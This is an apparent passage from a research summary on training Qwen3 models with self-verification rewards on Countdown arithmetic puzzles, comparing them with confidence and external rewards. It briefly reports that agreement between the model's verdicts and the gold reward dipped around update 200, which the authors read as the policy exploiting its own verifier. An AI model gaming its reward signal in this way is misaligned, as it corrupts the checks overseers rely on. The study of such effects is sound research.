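He and colleagues expect more from rewards that come from checking the answer. They tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Checking an expression takes a single calculation, without the search needed to find one. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles. They prompted the model to verify that each proposed expression used every number exactly once and reached the target, and the model's own true-or-false verdict was the reward.

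Both models reached higher accuracy on 1,000 separate puzzles with this reward than with average log-probability as the reward. The share of verdicts that matched the gold reward dropped around update 200, which He and colleagues interpret as the policy exploiting the verifier. The share then recovered and settled above one half, while the gold reward kept rising.

The rising gold reward is stronger evidence than the finding that the verifier agrees with the gold reward more than half the time, which could mean very little. If 80% of the expressions were correct, a verifier that always answered "true" would agree with the gold reward 80% of the time without distinguishing correct expressions from incorrect ones.

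The result also depended on how well the model followed instructions. The 1.7B base model learned only with the longer of two verification prompts, which included instructions not to solve the puzzle and to reject malformed expressions immediately. The instruction-tuned version learned with both prompts, improving from above 60% accuracy to above 80%.

He et al. classify self-verification as an external reward, like a compiler or a proof assistant. Unlike those fixed tools, a policy that judges itself can change as a judge with each training update. Self-verification is also a confidence reward if that term covers any reward computed only from the model's own probabilities or samples. Unlike other confidence rewards, it comes from a separate attempt to check the answer, so it can reject an expression that the model wrote with high confidence.

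For Countdown, a short program could check every expression, and it would not change during training. Self-verification would be most useful on problems where no such program exists, but on those problems, checking an answer may be about as hard for a model as producing one, as Song and colleagues found on factual questions.
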